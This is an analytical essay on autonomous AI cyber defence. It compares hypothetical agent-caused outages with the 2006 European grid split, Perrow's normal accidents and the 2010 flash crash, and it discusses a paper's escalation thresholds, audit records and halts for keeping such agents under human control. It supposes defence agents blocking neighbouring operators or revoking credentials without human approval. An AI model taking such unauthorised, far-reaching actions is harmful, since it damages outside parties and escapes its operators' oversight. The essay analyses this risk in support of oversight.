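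Automatic protection has also carried a failure across borders in the European power grid, though no cyber defence was involved. On 4 November 2006, a German operator switched off a high-voltage line so that a ship could pass under it. About half an hour later another line overloaded, and protective devices began switching off lines one after another. Each device protected its own line as designed, but the grid split into three parts and more than 15 million households lost power. Operators restored normal supply in under two hours.

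An autonomous cyber defence causing such an event remains hypothetical. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, describes a deliberately simplified scenario in which software at an electricity substation detects what appear to be malicious commands to the devices that protect power lines. Within milliseconds it isolates part of the network, reroutes control traffic and blocks outside sources. If one of those sources belongs to a grid operator in a neighbouring country, that operator loses a connection it may need, and its government might take the block for a hostile act.

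Yazdinejad and colleagues say that fully agentic defence, in which software chooses its own response, is still largely conceptual. On real grids, software normally can't operate physical switches without human authorisation. Their definition of agentic defence excludes systems that follow fixed playbooks, but a block affects a neighbouring operator in the same way whether an agent chose it or a playbook specified it.

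### Who would be responsible

After such a block, investigators might find that no person had approved it. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that responsibility would then be spread among the software's designers, its vendor, the company that installed it and the owner of the grid. They call the mismatch between fast actions and slow human accountability a "governance latency gap". Guidance from the G7, the OECD and the United Nations sets out principles such as transparency and responsibility, but barely covers what software may do in the milliseconds before anyone can review it. The UN's rules also cover the conduct of states, but private companies run most of the infrastructure.

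Their legal argument probably gives too much weight to intent. They write that attribution depends on identifiable human intent, but the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set no general requirement of intent. Under those articles, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Whether a mistaken block would break international law is a separate, harder question.

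Under Cyber Shield, it would matter where an agent's instructions came from. If a British energy company's agent blocked a foreign operator because of a national instruction, the UK might bear responsibility, whereas if the agent acted on the company's own policy, a claim would more likely be made against the company. Investigators could tell which had happened only from records of the instruction's source.

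A UK government policy paper lists accountability for autonomous defence, along with collateral damage, among the uncertainties facing the industry. The NSA and its partner agencies, including the NCSC, recommend explicit accountability and gradual deployment for AI agents. Trent (2026) says in *Don't Anoint the Agents*, a newsletter for security staff, that delegating a task does not delegate accountability for it. Under that principle, a hospital could not simply blame its software, but the principle leaves open how the hospital and the vendor should divide the cost.

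Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles. Operators should define in advance what the software may do, how long an action may last and what it may never touch. The software should refer cases to a person when they cross set thresholds. It should keep tamper-resistant records that outsiders can audit, and operators in different countries should agree on how to notify one another. The second principle takes the form of a rule. The software escalates and restricts its own actions if

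t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

where t is time, externality is the effect on outsiders, and T and the three τ values are limits that operators set.

The last condition undermines the rule's purpose. The paper starts from cases in which waiting for a person would be too slow, but the rule sends an action to a person, or reduces the software's authority, if the action would affect outsiders too much. In a grid that spans several countries, urgently isolating a system may well affect a neighbour. Operators could partly solve this by agreeing beforehand which cross-border actions need no approval. They would still need to estimate the effect on a neighbour's network, using information the neighbour may want to keep secret. Yazdinejad and colleagues have not tested the rule on a working system.

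### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are both complex (their parts interact in ways nobody planned or can easily observe) and tightly coupled (one event follows another too quickly for people to step in). Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while an indicator suggested it had closed, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. He called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

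Autonomous defence fits the description well, because a detector, a server-management program and thousands of retrying clients can interact in ways their designers never considered, and an isolation takes effect in seconds. Perrow also thought that the two properties require opposite kinds of management, since complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central instructions that everyone follows at once. Cyber Shield would face this conflict because it would have to combine local control with national blocks.

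Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous, complex work with very few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described American aircraft carriers, where crews train constantly and even the most junior person on deck can halt flight operations. They concluded that such practices can make organisations very reliable. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls behind an apparently excellent record, which supported Perrow's theory.

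Perrow distinguished accidents caused by unexpected combinations of failures from those in which one component fails and the rest follows predictably. The outages described earlier only partly support him. McAfee's and CrowdStrike's outages were predictable results of a single fault, since a test on one suitable machine would have revealed either fault. Microsoft's outage of July 2024 is a better example of an unexpected combination, because it required an automatic response to a real attack, a local power failure and an unrelated configuration error.

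The aircraft carrier is also an imperfect model, because its crew works at a pace people can follow, while an automated isolation can take milliseconds, too fast for anyone to call it off. The crew's habits are more useful before and after the action, such as when testing rules, practising overrides and letting any technician halt the software without fear of punishment. Better organisation could therefore prevent many of the documented failures, even if Perrow is right that it can never prevent every combination of faults.

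### The comparison with the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, used this "flash crash" in *Army of None* (2018) to warn that autonomous weapons could set off a "flash war". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an example of how interacting automated agents can destabilise a system.

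American regulators traced the crash largely to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts. The program set its pace at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

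This resembles the loops between automated defences. The selling program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, much as a detector might treat retries as a sign of attack. In both cases the software helps create the activity it measures. False signals may also have contributed to the crash. The trader Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders, though economists disagree about how much effect they had.

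The comparison doesn't hold for recovery. An automatic mechanism at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to rise. Low prices attract buyers, but there is no similar incentive to reconnect an isolated server. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a hospital can't undo the harm that isolating a server has already done to patients.

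Trading halts work because all orders for a contract pass through an exchange that can stop everyone at once. Networks mostly lack a central point like this. Scharre makes a similar point about war, where countries have no referee to call time out. A halt would also be less fair in cyber defence, because pausing enforcement actions would stop only the defenders, whereas a market pause stops both buyers and sellers.

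Even in markets, halts can cause trouble. Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares and funds after 2010, and exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of them on 24 August 2015. With so many securities paused, traders struggled to value the funds that held them.

Cyber Shield could in principle provide a limited halt. If hundreds of agents suddenly blocked the same address, a national service could stop passing on the verdict until someone had checked it, while leaving each organisation free to act on its own evidence. A real worm would produce the same surge of blocking, so the check would have to be quick.

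### The case that the damage would stay limited

Even a very large mistake would probably stop well short of a general collapse. Organisations use different equipment, so few faults can reach everything. Even the CrowdStrike update crashed only Windows machines that ran one company's product. Organisations also control their own networks, so a hospital that suspects that a shared list is wrong can disconnect from it without waiting for the rest of the country.

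Most enforcement actions are reversible, and past recoveries are encouraging. Google's list, YouTube's traffic and the European grid were back to normal within about two hours. CrowdStrike's customers had far more manual work, but nearly the usual number of sensors were back online within ten days. Engineers have practised this kind of recovery many times, and it is much easier than recovering from an attacker who destroys data.

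These protections are weaker if organisations adopt the same agents, give staff no way to work without the network, or let the software act on administrators' accounts. A failure is therefore most likely to stay limited when the software mistakenly blocks outside addresses, since removing one entry from a shared list can restore service almost everywhere. A mass revocation of credentials is the least likely to stay limited, because the people who could reverse it might be locked out as well.
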